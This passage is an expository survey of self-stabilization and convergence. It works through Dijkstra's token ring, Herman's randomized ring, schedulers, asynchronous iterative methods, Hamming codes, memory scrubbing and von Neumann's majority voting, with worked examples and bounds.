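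Starting at machine 1, ignore all the machines that match machine 0, up to the first one that does not. Let *d* be the number of times machine 0 would have to add 1 to reach a number that none of the remaining machines holds. In the state (1, 1, 2, 1), for example, machine 1 matches machine 0, and the remaining machines hold 2 and 1. Machine 0 would have to count from 1 to 3, so *d* is 2. Now let

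*V* = (*N* + 1)*d* + *W*.

As long as the ring has more than one privilege, every move lowers *V*:

- A move by any of machines 1 to *N* lowers *W* by at least 1. It does not raise *d*, because copying never brings a new number to the remaining machines.
- A move by machine 0 lowers *d* by at least 1, which takes at least *N* + 1 off *V*. It can make machine 1 privileged, but that adds only *N* to *W*.

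In the table, *V* starts at 18, drops to 14 on the first move and then falls by 1 on every move until it reaches 2. No scheduler could make it fall more slowly after the first move. Once only one privilege is left, *V* rises by *N* each time machine 0 moves, but this does not matter because a variant function only has to decrease while the system is outside the target set.

The same quantity limits how long recovery can take. Since *d* is at most *N* and *W* is at most *N*(*N* + 1)/2, *V* is at most 3*N*(*N* + 1)/2. One can improve on this slightly. A state with *d* = *N* loses at least *N* + 1 on its first move, any other state starts at least *N* + 1 below the maximum, and *V* is at least 3 whenever the ring has two or more privileges. Recovery therefore takes at most

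3*N*(*N* + 1)/2 − *N* − 2

moves. This is 13 for four machines, 24 for five and 14,749 for a hundred. PADEC contains a machine-checked proof that the figure is exact for every ring of at least four machines when *K* is at least the number of machines. No run takes longer, and at least one takes exactly that long.

A single wrong number can take many moves to repair. Suppose five machines with *K* = 5 are in the state (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) when a fault changes machine 2's number to 4. If the scheduler picks machine 2 next, it copies the 3 from its left neighbor and the ring recovers in one move. But if machine 3 copies the 4 first, the wrong number spreads. *V* is 15 after the fault, and the worst schedule takes 13 moves to get back to one privilege.

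Researchers often call a variant function a potential function. In *Dijkstra’s Token Ring*, Blin (2023) proves convergence with a potential function that also adds up weights for the tokens. *A Framework for Certified Self-Stabilization* (2016) uses potential functions in proofs that the Coq proof assistant can check. Every finite system that always recovers has a potential function, because the greatest number of moves that recovery could still take is one, but it can be hard to find one simple enough to work with. *Revisited Convergence of Dolev et al BFS Spanning Tree Algorithm* (2025) presents a new potential function for an older self-stabilizing algorithm that builds a tree connecting all the machines in a network. The paper gave the first constructive proof that the algorithm converges under the most general assumptions about the scheduler.

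### How many numbers the machines need

The missing-number argument requires *K* to be at least *N* + 1, the number of machines. In a ring of at least three machines, *K* = *N* is also enough. Machine 0 cannot move twice unless machine *N* changes its number in between, so machine *N* must eventually copy machine *N* − 1. Those two machines then hold the same number, so machines 1 to *N* hold at most *N* − 1 different numbers. One of the *N* possible numbers is therefore missing, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

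Dijkstra proved this bound in the 1973 manuscript, but in the 1974 paper he mentioned it in a one-line note and left out the proofs. Most later proofs assumed that *K* was greater than *N*. Hoepman (1999) presented the sharper result in *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K = N* as contrary to common belief, after looking for a counterexample and finding none.

Fokkink and colleagues then checked a proof of it in PVS, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. They started from an existing PVS proof by Qadeer and Shankar for *K* > *N* and replaced the part that counts the numbers. The checking took less than a day once they had the idea.

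With *K* = *N* − 1, the ring can fail to recover. The smallest example has four machines and only the numbers 0 and 1. *Dijkstra's stabilizing token ring algorithm*, a blog post by a teacher of distributed systems, describes students acting it out by standing in a ring with their hands up for 1 and down for 0. If the scheduler keeps picking machines 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order, the ring goes through

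1010 → 1011 → 1001 → 1101 → 0101 → 0100 → 0110 → 0010 → 1010

and is back where it started. Three machines are privileged at every point. Each machine moves twice in the loop, so it would not help to require the scheduler to give every machine its turn.

This ring has 16 states. Eight have one privilege, and the other eight are all in the loop, so no corrupted state is certain to recover. The ring resembles Flint's bottle cap in this respect.

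Larger rings with *K* = *N* − 1 have similar loops. Start with each machine from 1 to *N* one below its left neighbor, wrapping around, and let machines *N*, *N* − 1 and so on down to 0 each move once. Every number is then one higher than before, and the same thing can happen again. (Fokkink and colleagues describe a loop in which the numbers go up around the ring, but that version works only for four machines.)

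A program can also test small rings exhaustively. Fokkink and colleagues cite Tsuchiya and others, who checked rings of up to nine machines from every possible starting state. This soon becomes impractical as rings grow, since nine machines with nine possible numbers each already have about 387 million states. In *On the Self-Stabilization of Dijkstra’s Asynchronous Token Circulation* (2026), Khoualdia, Cherif and colleagues turn the question into a logic problem so that a solver can search for loops among illegitimate states. They reduce the work by using a symmetry of the ring, which is that adding the same amount to every machine's number doesn't change the ring's behavior.

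Dijkstra's other two solutions need at most four and three states per machine, however long the ring is, but most of the machines have to read both neighbors.

### Counting the legitimate states

A ring of five machines with *K* = 5 has 5⁵ = 3,125 states, of which 85 have exactly one privileged machine. If that machine is machine 0, all the numbers are equal, which gives 5 states. If it is one of the other four, the machines before it all hold one number, and it and the machines after it all hold a different one. The privileged machine can be in 4 places, with 5 choices for the first number and 4 for the second, which gives 80 states.

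Counting the other states in the same way gives the full distribution.

| Privileged machines | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85 |
| 2 | 360 |
| 3 | 1,160 |
| 4 | 1,260 |
| 5 | 260 |

A ring that starts at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and suffers no faults visits only 25 of the 85 states. Machine 0 changes to 1, the others copy it one by one, machine 0 changes to 2, and so on, until the ring returns to its starting state after 25 moves. When a state on this cycle contains two different numbers, the second is one less than the first (or 4 if the first is 0). The first number can take 5 values and the switch to the second can occur in 4 places, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 such states, plus the 5 in which all the numbers are equal.

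The other 60 states also have exactly one privilege, but the difference between their two numbers is wrong. One of them is (3, 3, 0, 0, 0). From there the ring must go through (3, 3, 3, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3, 3, 0) to (3, 3, 3, 3, 3), which is on the cycle. The ring cannot return to (3, 3, 0, 0, 0) without another fault, because only one move is possible from each state on the cycle. All 60 states reach the cycle within four moves.

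These states break Dijkstra's fourth requirement, that any legitimate state can lead to any other. In the printed version of Dijkstra's paper, the legitimate states are those with exactly one privilege, which means all 85, and no sequence of moves leads from (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) to (3, 3, 0, 0, 0). The requirement holds only if the legitimate states are the 25 on the cycle. The wording in Dijkstra's manuscript is slightly different, "a set of (those) states", and could allow a smaller set.

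Later authors differ on which states they call legitimate. Hoepman includes only the states on the cycle. Fokkink and colleagues do the same and call any state with one privilege "stable". In PADEC, every state with one privilege is legitimate, so its worst-case figures give the time to reach that larger set.

The difference does not matter for sharing a printer, because only one machine can print in any of the 85 states. But an observer who saw (3, 3, 0, 0, 0) would know that the ring had either suffered a fault or started in an unusual state. Once the ring is on the cycle, its state does not show whether a fault ever happened.

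### A target that keeps moving

The recovered ring keeps changing, whereas Newton's method settles on a number. None of the 25 states on the ring's cycle is a fixed point, so the target set satisfies closure only as a whole. A clock's hour hand also cycles forever, but its cycle includes every position it can have, so it has nothing to recover from. The ring's cycle contains only 1 in 125 of its possible states, and the ring reaches it from all the others.

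The ring's target is a cycle of states. After recovering from a fault, the ring goes through the same states in the same order as a fault-free run, but it is usually at a different point in the cycle after the same number of moves. By contrast, a disturbed run of Newton's method can end with exactly the same bits as an undisturbed one, as it does for √2.

Some self-stabilizing algorithms come to rest. *A Framework for Certified Self-Stabilization* calls an algorithm silent if the variables its machines use to communicate eventually stop changing. An algorithm that divides a network into groups can be silent, because the groups can stay as they are. A token ring can't be silent, because the other machines would wait forever if the token stopped moving.

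A ring can also reach a single token without its machines taking turns holding it. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) discusses a different protocol, in which machines pass tokens left or right at random and tokens that meet merge. In one setting, the ring ends up with a single token with probability 1, but also ends up in a state where only one particular machine has it. This cannot happen in Dijkstra's ring. When only one machine is privileged, the scheduler has to pick it, and its move passes the privilege to the right, so every machine gets a turn in each round of *N* + 1 moves.

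For this reason, some definitions refer to behavior as well as states. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois require a legitimate token ring to have exactly one token and to behave correctly over an infinite run. Notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics define self-stabilization entirely in terms of runs, each of which must eventually become correct and remain so, whatever state it started in. Under that definition, it does not matter whether there are 85 legitimate states or 25, because every run ends up on the cycle.

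### No machine can tell

Each machine in the ring can read only two numbers, its own and its left neighbor's. In the five-machine ring, suppose machine 2 holds 2 and its left neighbor holds 3. The state could be (3, 3, 2, 2, 2), in which only machine 2 is privileged, or (0, 3, 2, 1, 4), in which every machine except machine 0 is privileged. Machine 2 reads the same two numbers in both states, so it has to make the same move.

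Extra memory would not let a machine reliably detect that the ring has recovered. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) considers giving a machine a bit that means everything is in order, but a fault could set that bit while the rest of the ring was still corrupt. Counting moves would have the same problem. A ring of five machines must have recovered after 24 moves without a fault, but a fault could also set the counter to 24.

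The machines can never stop checking, because the algorithm has to work from every starting state. *Topological Self-Stabilization with Name-Passing Process Calculi* explains that if every machine had a finished state, a fault could put them all in that state at once, and nothing would repair the damage.

Detecting that the ring has recovered requires a mechanism outside the algorithm. Beauquier, Pilard and Rozoy describe an approach by Lin and Simon that adds an observing process at every machine, and propose one with a single observer, which requires fewer resources. The observer's memory must be protected from the faults, or they could corrupt its report.

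The ring does not provide mutual exclusion until it has recovered. Before then, several machines may use the printer at once, even though each is following the rules. A machine can never determine whether it is the only one entitled to use the printer, so if it waited to find out, it would wait forever.

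## The order in which parts are updated

Dijkstra's ring recovers no matter which privileged machine the scheduler picks. Many other systems recover under some schedules and fail under others, even with the same rules and starting state. Dijkstra had come across an example in a puzzle about points on a circle shortly before he designed the ring.

### Points around a circle

The puzzle appears in a short note from August 1973, *The solution to a cyclic relaxation problem* (Dijkstra, 1973). In it, *N* points, numbered from 0 to *N* − 1, start anywhere on a circle of circumference 1. Each adjustment moves one point to the middle of the clockwise arc from the point with the previous number to the point with the next number. The numbering wraps around, so point 0 follows point *N* − 1. The question is whether repeated adjustments make the points settle.

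If all the points move at the same time, they may never settle. Dijkstra gives this example with three points.

| | Point 0 | Point 1 | Point 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After one step | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| After two steps | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each point jumps to the opposite side of the circle and back, forever. If the same three points move one at a time, in the order 0, 1, 2, the first round takes them to 1/2, 11/12 and 5/24. After the second round, the clockwise distance from each point to the next is within about 0.01 of 1/3.

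Dijkstra proved that this always works by tracking the clockwise path from each point to the next-numbered one. Adjusting a point divides a path shorter than the whole circle into two equal parts, so both paths that meet at the point become shorter than half the circle. For the same reason, they stay that short after any later adjustment. Once every path is this short, two neighboring paths together are shorter than the whole circle, so adjusting the point between them replaces both lengths with their average.

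From then on, the total length of the paths is fixed. It is a whole number of circuits, *m*, because the paths start and end at point 0. Repeated averaging brings every length to *m*/*N*, because the sum of the squared lengths falls whenever two unequal lengths are averaged. Dijkstra suggests imagining rubber bands between the points. The proof requires only that no point ever stops being updated.

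He also remarks that once all the paths are short, the points could go back to moving simultaneously. That is safe for an odd number of points, but an even number may still fail to settle. Four points at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 have path lengths of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. A simultaneous move replaces each length with the average of the two beside it, which gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the next move restores the original lengths.

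The note ends with a version in which positions must be whole multiples of 1/*p*, and midpoints that fall between two multiples round anticlockwise. If *mp* is not divisible by *N*, the lengths cannot all be equal, so some paths remain one unit longer than the rest. These longer paths travel clockwise around the circle forever. When there is only one, it behaves much like the token in Dijkstra's ring.

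### Kinds of scheduler

According to the note, the problem arose from the study of self-stabilizing systems, which had just begun. In the manuscript on the ring, written less than two months later, Dijkstra says the problem gave him the idea for the scheduler. He imagined a "demon" in the middle of the ring that tells one machine at a time to adjust itself, and he required that every machine receive infinitely many commands. Otherwise, the demon could keep commanding a machine that had no privilege, and nothing would ever change. In the published version, the demon picks only privileged machines, so the ring recovers without this requirement.

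*A Taxonomy of Daemons in Self-Stabilization* (Dubois and Tixeuil, 2011) defines a scheduler by the set of runs it permits. The main kinds of scheduler differ in how many machines may move at once and whether the scheduler may neglect a machine.

| Scheduler | Restriction on its choices |
|---|---|
| Central | It picks one machine at a time |
| Distributed | It picks any group of machines that are able to move, and they move together |
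| Weakly fair | It eventually picks any machine that remains able to move |
| Strongly fair | It eventually picks any machine that is able to move infinitely often, even with interruptions |
| Unfair | It may neglect a machine forever, provided that some other machine can move |

A scheduler can combine these restrictions, for example by being both central and weakly fair. A proof of self-stabilization treats the scheduler as an adversary that makes the worst choices the restrictions allow. An algorithm that recovers under one scheduler therefore recovers under any other that permits only some of the same runs.

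A distributed scheduler permits every run that a central one does, and more, so some algorithms that work under a central scheduler fail under a distributed one. In Dubois and Tixeuil's example, neighboring machines in a network must have different colors. A machine with the same color as a neighbor switches to the first color that none of its neighbors has. If neighbors never move together, each move removes at least one clash and creates none, so the network recovers. But if all the machines start white and move together, they all turn black, then all turn white again, and keep alternating forever.

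Even a strongly fair scheduler can keep the four-machine ring that uses only the numbers 0 and 1 in its loop of eight illegitimate states. Gouda fairness, the strongest condition in the taxonomy, would break the loop. It requires that if a state recurs infinitely often, every move possible from that state eventually happens. The loop includes the state 1010, where the scheduler would eventually have to pick machine 1, which leads to 1110, a state with only one privilege. Under Gouda fairness, an algorithm always recovers if every state has a route to a legitimate state. A scheduler that picks machines at random satisfies Gouda fairness with probability 1.

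### Why identical machines can fail

In 1973, Dijkstra argued that a ring of identical machines can stay symmetrical forever. His argument applies whenever the number of machines is composite and each machine's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbors' states.

Six identical machines in a ring have the states *a*, *b*, *c*, *a*, *b*, *c*. The scheduler picks machine 0 and then machine 3. They are not neighbors, so machine 0's move does not change anything machine 3 reads. Both machines started in state *a* with the same states on either side, so they move to the same new state, *d*, and the ring becomes *d*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *b*, *c*. The scheduler then picks machines 1 and 4, then 2 and 5, and starts again.

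The schedule is fair because every machine gets its turn. After each pair of moves, opposite machines are in the same state, so the number of privileged machines is even and the ring can never settle into having exactly one. The same construction works for any composite number of machines, because the scheduler can pick equally spaced machines that are not neighbors.

With a prime number of machines, the only symmetrical states are those in which all the machines are alike, and a central scheduler's first move must break that symmetry. The argument then fails, but its failure does not show that a solution exists. Under a distributed scheduler, any number of machines will stay alike if they all start alike and always move together.

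### Herman's random ring

Random choices can break the symmetry. In a ring that Ted Herman proposed in 1990, all the machines are identical and move simultaneously. The number of machines, *N*, must be odd. Each machine stores one bit and reads the bit of its counterclockwise neighbor. If the two bits differ, the machine keeps its bit. If they are equal, it keeps or flips its bit with equal probability.

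A machine has a token when its bit equals its neighbor's, and flipping the bit passes the token clockwise. If a token arrives at a machine that is keeping its own, both tokens disappear. The ring has an odd number of machines, and the bit changes an even number of times around it, so the number of places where the bit stays the same is odd. The ring therefore always has at least one token. Since tokens disappear in pairs, the ring ends up with exactly one, with probability 1.

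For three tokens, there is an exact formula for the average recovery time. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the gaps between them, so that *a* + *b* + *c* = *N*. When a token advances, it lengthens the gap behind it and shortens the gap in front. Because of this, the changes in those two gaps have an average product of −1/4. Multiplying by the third gap and adding up the three cases shows that *abc* falls by an average of (*a* + *b* + *c*)/4, or *N*/4, per step. (The product of all three changes is always zero, because at least two of the tokens make the same choice.)

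The quantity 4*abc*/*N* therefore falls by exactly 1 per step on average and reaches zero when two tokens meet, so the expected recovery time equals its starting value. With nine machines and tokens three places apart, this is 4 × 27/9 = 12 steps. For a given *N*, equal gaps give the largest value, 4*N*²/27.

McIver and Morgan conjectured that no starting state takes longer than 4*N*²/27 steps on average (about 0.148*N*²), however many tokens it has. This is surprising because more tokens need more collisions. Over the following decade, a series of papers lowered the proven limit to about 0.156*N*². Bruna, Grigore and colleagues then proved the conjecture in *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* (2015) by constructing a function of the gaps between tokens that falls by at least 1 per step on average and never exceeds 4*N*²/27. This function is a probabilistic counterpart of a variant function.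 It can rise in a single step, so the theorem limits only the average recovery time, not the length of an individual run.

Small faults take much less time to repair. If one bit flips in a ring with a single token, the flip either moves the token or creates two new ones next to each other. In the second case one gap is 1, so the formula gives at most (*N* − 1)²/*N* steps, which is less than *N*. For 99 machines, this is about 97 steps, compared with 1,452 for three equally spaced tokens. *On Stabilization in Herman's Algorithm* (2011) shows more generally that the expected time to recover from a bounded number of errors grows only in proportion to *N*.

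These results depend on the machines moving simultaneously. Dubois and Tixeuil describe an adversarial schedule for two tokens, in a version where tokens that meet merge into one. The scheduler activates the machine with the first token until the coin toss makes it pass the token on, then does the same with the second token. Both tokens have now advanced one place and are as far apart as before, so the scheduler can keep them from meeting by repeating this forever.

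*On Stabilization in Herman's Algorithm* also reports that an asynchronous version behaves much like the original. The two findings are compatible because the adversary chooses the next machine after seeing the coin tosses. Machines that act at times unrelated to the tosses would follow the adversary's schedule only by luck.

### Limiting the number of faults

The other way to avoid the problem in Dijkstra's argument is to keep the machines identical and deterministic but not require them to recover from every state. The symmetrical states in his argument are far from any legitimate state, since faults may have to corrupt half of a ring with one token to make its two halves match.

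Genolini and Tixeuil, in *k-stabilization is Strictly Stronger than Self-stabilization*, define the number of faults as the number of machines whose states differ from those in the nearest legitimate state. They give a token-passing algorithm for identical machines that works in a ring of any size *n*, provided there are at most (*n* − 1)/8 faults. For instance, a ring of 41 machines can recover from five faults.

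The algorithm makes tokens move at different speeds. Each machine tracks the distance to the nearest token behind it. A token with a long enough clear stretch behind it moves every two rounds, while a token with another close behind it moves more slowly. The limit on faults guarantees that at least one token has a long clear stretch, so it moves at full speed and eventually catches and removes the slower ones. The time this takes is proportional to the number of faults that occurred, even if the ring could have tolerated more. The proof assumes that all the machines act at the same time.

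The basin now contains only states with no more than the permitted number of faults, so a second group of faults may push the ring out of the basin if it arrives before the ring has repaired the first.

### Updates that use old values

Numerical programs that run on many processors also have to deal with the order of updates. Each processor updates some of the unknowns and sends the new values to the others. In a synchronous program, all the processors wait for these values before starting the next iteration. *Parallel and distributed iterative algorithms* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) describes the asynchronous alternative, in which each processor continues with whatever values it has. Some of these may be out of date, and messages may arrive in the wrong order, but fast processors don't have to wait for slow ones.

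Consider the linear iteration *x* ← *Bx* + *c*, where *B* is a matrix and *x* and *c* are vectors. If all the components update together, it converges from every start exactly when ρ(*B*) is below 1, where ρ(*B*), the spectral radius, is the size of the largest eigenvalue. Chazan and Miranker (1969), in *Chaotic relaxation*, found the corresponding condition for asynchronous updates:

ρ(|*B*|) < 1,

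where |*B*| is *B* with each entry replaced by its absolute value. If this holds, the iteration converges whatever the order and delays, as long as every component keeps updating and newer values eventually replace old ones. If it does not hold, some permitted schedule prevents convergence.

The asynchronous condition is stricter because ρ(|*B*|) is never smaller than ρ(*B*). Positive and negative entries may cancel when all the components update together, and a different order can spoil the cancellation. Two variables are enough to show this:

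*x* ← *x* − *y* and *y* ← *x* − *y*.

If *x* and *y* update together, each becomes *x* − *y*, and the next update makes both 0. Every starting point therefore reaches (0, 0) in at most two steps. For example, (1, 0) goes to (1, 1) and then to (0, 0).

Now suppose that *y* updates first and *x* then uses the new *y*. From the same start, (1, 0), the run goes as follows.

| Round | New *y* | New *x* |
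|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | −3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | −3 |

Apart from their signs, these are the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 per round. The run diverges even though the variables take turns and neither uses an old value. Every entry of |*B*| is 1, so ρ(|*B*|) is 2, while ρ(*B*) is 0.

Other systems converge when their parts update one at a time but not when they all update together. Suppose the Jacobi method is solving three equations, and each unknown's new error is −0.6 times the sum of the other two errors. If all three errors start at 1 and update together, they become −1.2, then 1.44, and keep growing in size. If they update one at a time, the first round gives −1.2, 0.12 and 0.65, the second gives −0.46, −0.11 and 0.34, and the errors converge to zero.

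The matrix of these equations is symmetric and has positive eigenvalues, so solving them means minimizing the same kind of function as in steepest descent. Updating one unknown moves the estimate to the function's lowest point in that direction, so it never raises the function's value. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Stability of Asynchronous Iterative Processes*, notes that for such systems one-at-a-time updates converge in any order, as long as every unknown is updated infinitely often.

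In *Convergence Models and Surprising Results for the Asynchronous Jacobi Method*, Wolfson-Pou and Chow show that the asynchronous Jacobi method can converge when the synchronous one does not. When processors run at different speeds, some unknowns update before others and their new values become available sooner, so the method acts partly like one-at-a-time updating. In their experiments, convergence improved as the number of processes increased. This is consistent with Chazan and Miranker's condition, which guarantees convergence under every permitted schedule, including the synchronous one.

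### Nested boxes

In 1983 Dimitri Bertsekas proved a theorem that also covers nonlinear iterations. Suppose *f* is an update rule with fixed point *x*\*, and there are sets *X*₀, *X*₁, *X*₂, …, each inside the one before, that shrink to *x*\*. The theorem has two conditions:

- Updating all the components together takes every state in *Xₖ* to a state in *Xₖ*₊₁.
- Each *Xₖ* is a box, meaning that it specifies the allowed values of each component separately and contains every combination of them.

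An asynchronous run that starts in *X*₀ then converges to *x*\*, under the same conditions on updates and delays as before.

To see why, suppose that all the values stored by the processors or in transit between them come from *Xₖ*. A processor may combine values of different ages, but the combination still lies in *Xₖ* because *Xₖ* is a box. The component it computes is therefore within the range for that component in *Xₖ*₊₁. Once every component has updated and the older values are no longer in use, all the values come from *Xₖ*₊₁, and the argument repeats with the smaller box.

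The example with *x* − *y* meets the first condition but not the second. Simultaneous updates take the whole plane to the line *x* = *y*, and then take that line to (0, 0). The line is not a box, because it contains (1, 1) and (0, 0) but not (1, 0), which combines the first component of one with the second component of the other. Similarly, a contraction that shrinks ordinary straight-line distance need not converge asynchronously, because the sets around its fixed point are round. Under Chazan and Miranker's condition, suitable boxes exist, and each side shrinks by a fixed factor.

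In *Distributed Asynchronous Relaxation Methods for Convex Network Flow Problems*, Bertsekas and El Baz (1987) applied the theorem to a problem in which each processor sets a price at one point of a network. Their update rule is monotone, meaning that raising the other prices never lowers the price a processor chooses. They start with a list of low prices that the rule can only raise and a list of high prices that it can only lower. All the lists between these two form a box, and each round of updates moves its edges inward. The method converges to the best prices if they are unique once one price has been set to 0. Otherwise, it may not converge. In one example, two processors that update together alternate forever between the prices (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

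Tsitsiklis showed that if a system updates one part at a time using current values and converges in every fair order, then under mild conditions its convergence can be proved with nested sets. These sets need not be boxes. No update may leave a set, and from each set outside the target, at least one of the updates must lead into a smaller one. The sets amount to a variant function that never rises and must eventually fall. This is a weaker requirement than in Dijkstra's ring, where the function must fall on every move.

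For a system with finitely many states, Tsitsiklis gives a simpler test. The system fails to converge under some fair order exactly when it has a loop that uses every update at least once and avoids the target. The eight-state loop in the ring with two numbers is an example. Checking for such loops takes time polynomial in the number of states.

### Limits on delay

Some iterations converge only if there is a limit on how old the values they use can be. *Partially Asynchronous, Parallel Algorithms for Network Flow and Other Problems* (Tseng, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1990) begins with two processors that each copy the other's number. If the numbers are 1 and 0 and both processors copy at the same time, they swap numbers forever. Moving each number only part of the way toward the other prevents this. If both move halfway, they agree on ½ after one step.

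Long delays can bring the problem back. Suppose the processors start at 1 and 0, exchange numbers, and then each make three halfway moves toward the number they received. They reach 1/8 and 7/8, so they have nearly swapped places and still differ by 3/4. After the next exchange they make four moves, which multiplies the difference by 7/8. Five moves after the following exchange multiply it by 15/16, and so on. The difference never falls below 0.57, even though both processors keep updating and every message arrives. The delays have to keep growing for this to happen. Tseng and colleagues prove that for a class of iterations that includes this one, any fixed limit on the delays, however large, guarantees convergence.

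Requiring a finite system to apply each of its updates at least once in every *M* steps can make convergence harder to check. Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether such a system always converges is NP-hard. The loop test for unrestricted fair orders no longer works, because a loop may go more than *M* steps without applying one of the updates.

"Tends toward the target" therefore has no definite meaning until the allowed update schedules are specified. With simultaneous updates, the *x* − *y* example has the whole plane as its basin and easily satisfies Flint's definition. If *y* always updates before *x*, the basin is the line on which *y* is about 0.618 times *x*. If the updates may happen in any fair order, (0, 0) is the only state from which every permitted run converges. The basin is no larger than the target set in that case, so the two rules no longer make an optimizing system.

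## Error-correcting codes and memories

Newton's method converges to √2 from any positive estimate, and Dijkstra's ring returns to the same cycle after any fault. Neither needs information about its state before the fault to recover. Recovery is harder for a memory, because it must return to the particular state it held.

Richard Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, showed how to find and correct an error when only one bit is wrong. He worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had built two computers with 8,900 relays between them. Two or three relays failed each day. The computers detected these failures but often stopped, and nobody was there to restart them at night. Hamming wanted machines that could find the wrong digit and correct it themselves.

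### Decoding one corrupted word

Hamming's code for four data bits uses a seven-bit word. The encoder puts the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, then sets positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of three overlapping groups of positions contains an even number of 1s. For example, the data 1100 become the codeword 0111100.

Suppose a fault flips position 5, which leaves 0111000. The decoder counts the 1s in each group.

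| Check | Positions | Bits found | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | Odd, so the check fails |
| Second | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Even, so the check passes |
| Third | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Odd, so the check fails |

Writing the check results from third to first, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, gives 101. This is 5 in binary, so the decoder flips position 5 and recovers 0111100. This works because the first group contains the positions whose three-digit binary form ends in 1, the second those with a 1 in the middle, and the third those that begin with 1. An error at position 5 therefore makes only the first and third checks fail. If all three checks pass, the result is 000 and the decoder changes nothing, so every codeword is a fixed point.

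If the fault flips positions 5 and 6, the word becomes 0111010. The first two checks fail and the third passes, because it covers both flipped bits and they cancel. The result is 011, or 3, so the decoder flips position 3 and returns 0101010. This is a valid codeword, but its data bits are 0010 instead of 1100.

The same thing happens with any two flips. A check fails if it covers exactly one of them, so the result has a 1 wherever the binary forms of the two positions differ. It can't be 000, because the positions are different, and it can't equal either position, because neither is 000. So the decoder always flips a third bit, leaving the word with three errors.

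### Two target sets

The code has 16 codewords, one for each choice of the four data bits, and any two of them differ in at least three positions. Each codeword and the seven words that differ from it in one bit form a group of eight, and no word belongs to two groups. The 16 groups therefore contain all 16 × 8 = 128 seven-bit words. The decoder maps each word to the codeword in its group.

If the target set is all 16 codewords, the basin is the whole state space, and the decoder is self-stabilizing because it reaches a codeword in one pass from any state. If the target is only the stored codeword, the basin has just eight states, a sixteenth of the total, because a word with two or more flipped bits always decodes to a different codeword.

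Only the second target preserves the data. A program that replaced every word with 0000000 would also reach a codeword from every starting state, but it would store nothing. To store four bits, a system needs 16 separate targets whose basins do not overlap. A larger basin for one message therefore leaves fewer states for the others, and the average basin can contain at most a sixteenth of the states.

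Hamming used this argument to limit how many codewords a code can have. If a code corrects any single-bit error in words of *n* bits, each codeword must have its own group of *n* + 1 words, so the code has at most 2ⁿ/(*n* + 1) codewords. For seven bits the limit is exactly 16. For six bits it is just over nine, and Hamming's method gives eight codewords, leaving eight of the 64 words outside every group.

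Hamming added an eighth bit to his seven-bit code to make the total number of 1s even. The 16 codewords and the words one flip away from them then account for 144 of the 256 possible words. Each of the other 112 is two flips away from four different codewords, so the decoder cannot tell which one was the original, but it can report a double error instead of guessing.

### Checking a memory at intervals

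To protect data for a long time, a computer can read each word at regular intervals, decode it and write the result back. Engineers call this memory scrubbing. Suppose each bit flips with probability *p* between one pass and the next, independently of the others, and that the decoder itself never fails. The data survive if at most one of the seven bits flips, so the probability of losing them in one interval is

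1 − (1 − *p*)⁷ − 7*p*(1 − *p*)⁶ ≈ 21*p*².

The 21 is the number of ways to choose two bits out of seven. With *p* = 0.001, the memory loses a word about once in 48,000 intervals, whereas four unprotected bits would last about 250 intervals. With the eighth bit, the memory detects a double error about once in 36,000 intervals. It returns a wrong word without warning only when at least three bits flip, which happens about once in 18 million intervals.

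Frequent passes help because they leave less time for a second bit to flip before the first is corrected. If each bit flips at a small rate λ and the interval between passes is τ, then *p* is about λτ. The loss per interval is 21λ²τ², and dividing by τ gives a loss rate of 21λ²τ, so halving the interval halves the loss rate.

No interval between correction passes makes the memory permanent. Linear solvers that are contractions stay within a fixed distance of the answer under persistent noise only if the size of each error is limited, whereas random flips can change any number of bits at once. After a double flip, the decoder writes a wrong codeword, which later passes preserve as reliably as the original. In the long run, such errors move the stored word among all 16 codewords until each is equally likely.

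The calculation also assumes that checking is harmless. If each pass has a probability *s* of ruining the word, the loss rate becomes

21λ²τ + *s*/τ,

which is lowest when τ = √(*s*/21)/λ. For a flip rate of 0.001 per day and *s* = 10⁻⁷, the best interval is about 1 hour 40 minutes. Checking more often than that loses more data than it saves. A more reliable memory needs protection for the correcting parts too.

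### Majorities of unreliable parts

John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked what one can build when every part sometimes fails. He gave the lectures in 1952 and published them in 1956. One of his examples is a part that stores a bit by feeding its output back into itself, and makes an error with probability ε in each cycle. If *r* is the probability that the bit is still right, its next value is

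(1 − ε)*r* + ε(1 − *r*),

which is closer to ½ by a factor of 1 − 2ε. This is a contraction, and its fixed point is a coin toss. With an error rate of 1%, the bit is right only about 57% of the time after 100 cycles.

Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies and take a majority vote. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting part also gives the wrong output with probability ε, so the new error probability is

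ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε = 0.01, repeated votes reduce an error probability of 0.3 to 0.22, 0.13, 0.06, 0.02 and then 0.011, and it settles at about 0.0103. Any starting value below ½ converges to the same limit. The error probability never reaches zero, because the last vote can always fail, but errors stop accumulating.

When ε is below 1/6, the formula has three fixed points: a low error rate close to ε, ½, and a rate as far above ½ as the first is below it. As ε rises to 1/6, the outer two move toward ½ and merge with it. Above 1/6, every starting value leads to ½, and voting cannot preserve the data. Voting performs poorly even well below this threshold. The error rate settles at about 11% when ε is 0.08, less than half the threshold, and at about 38% when ε is 0.16.

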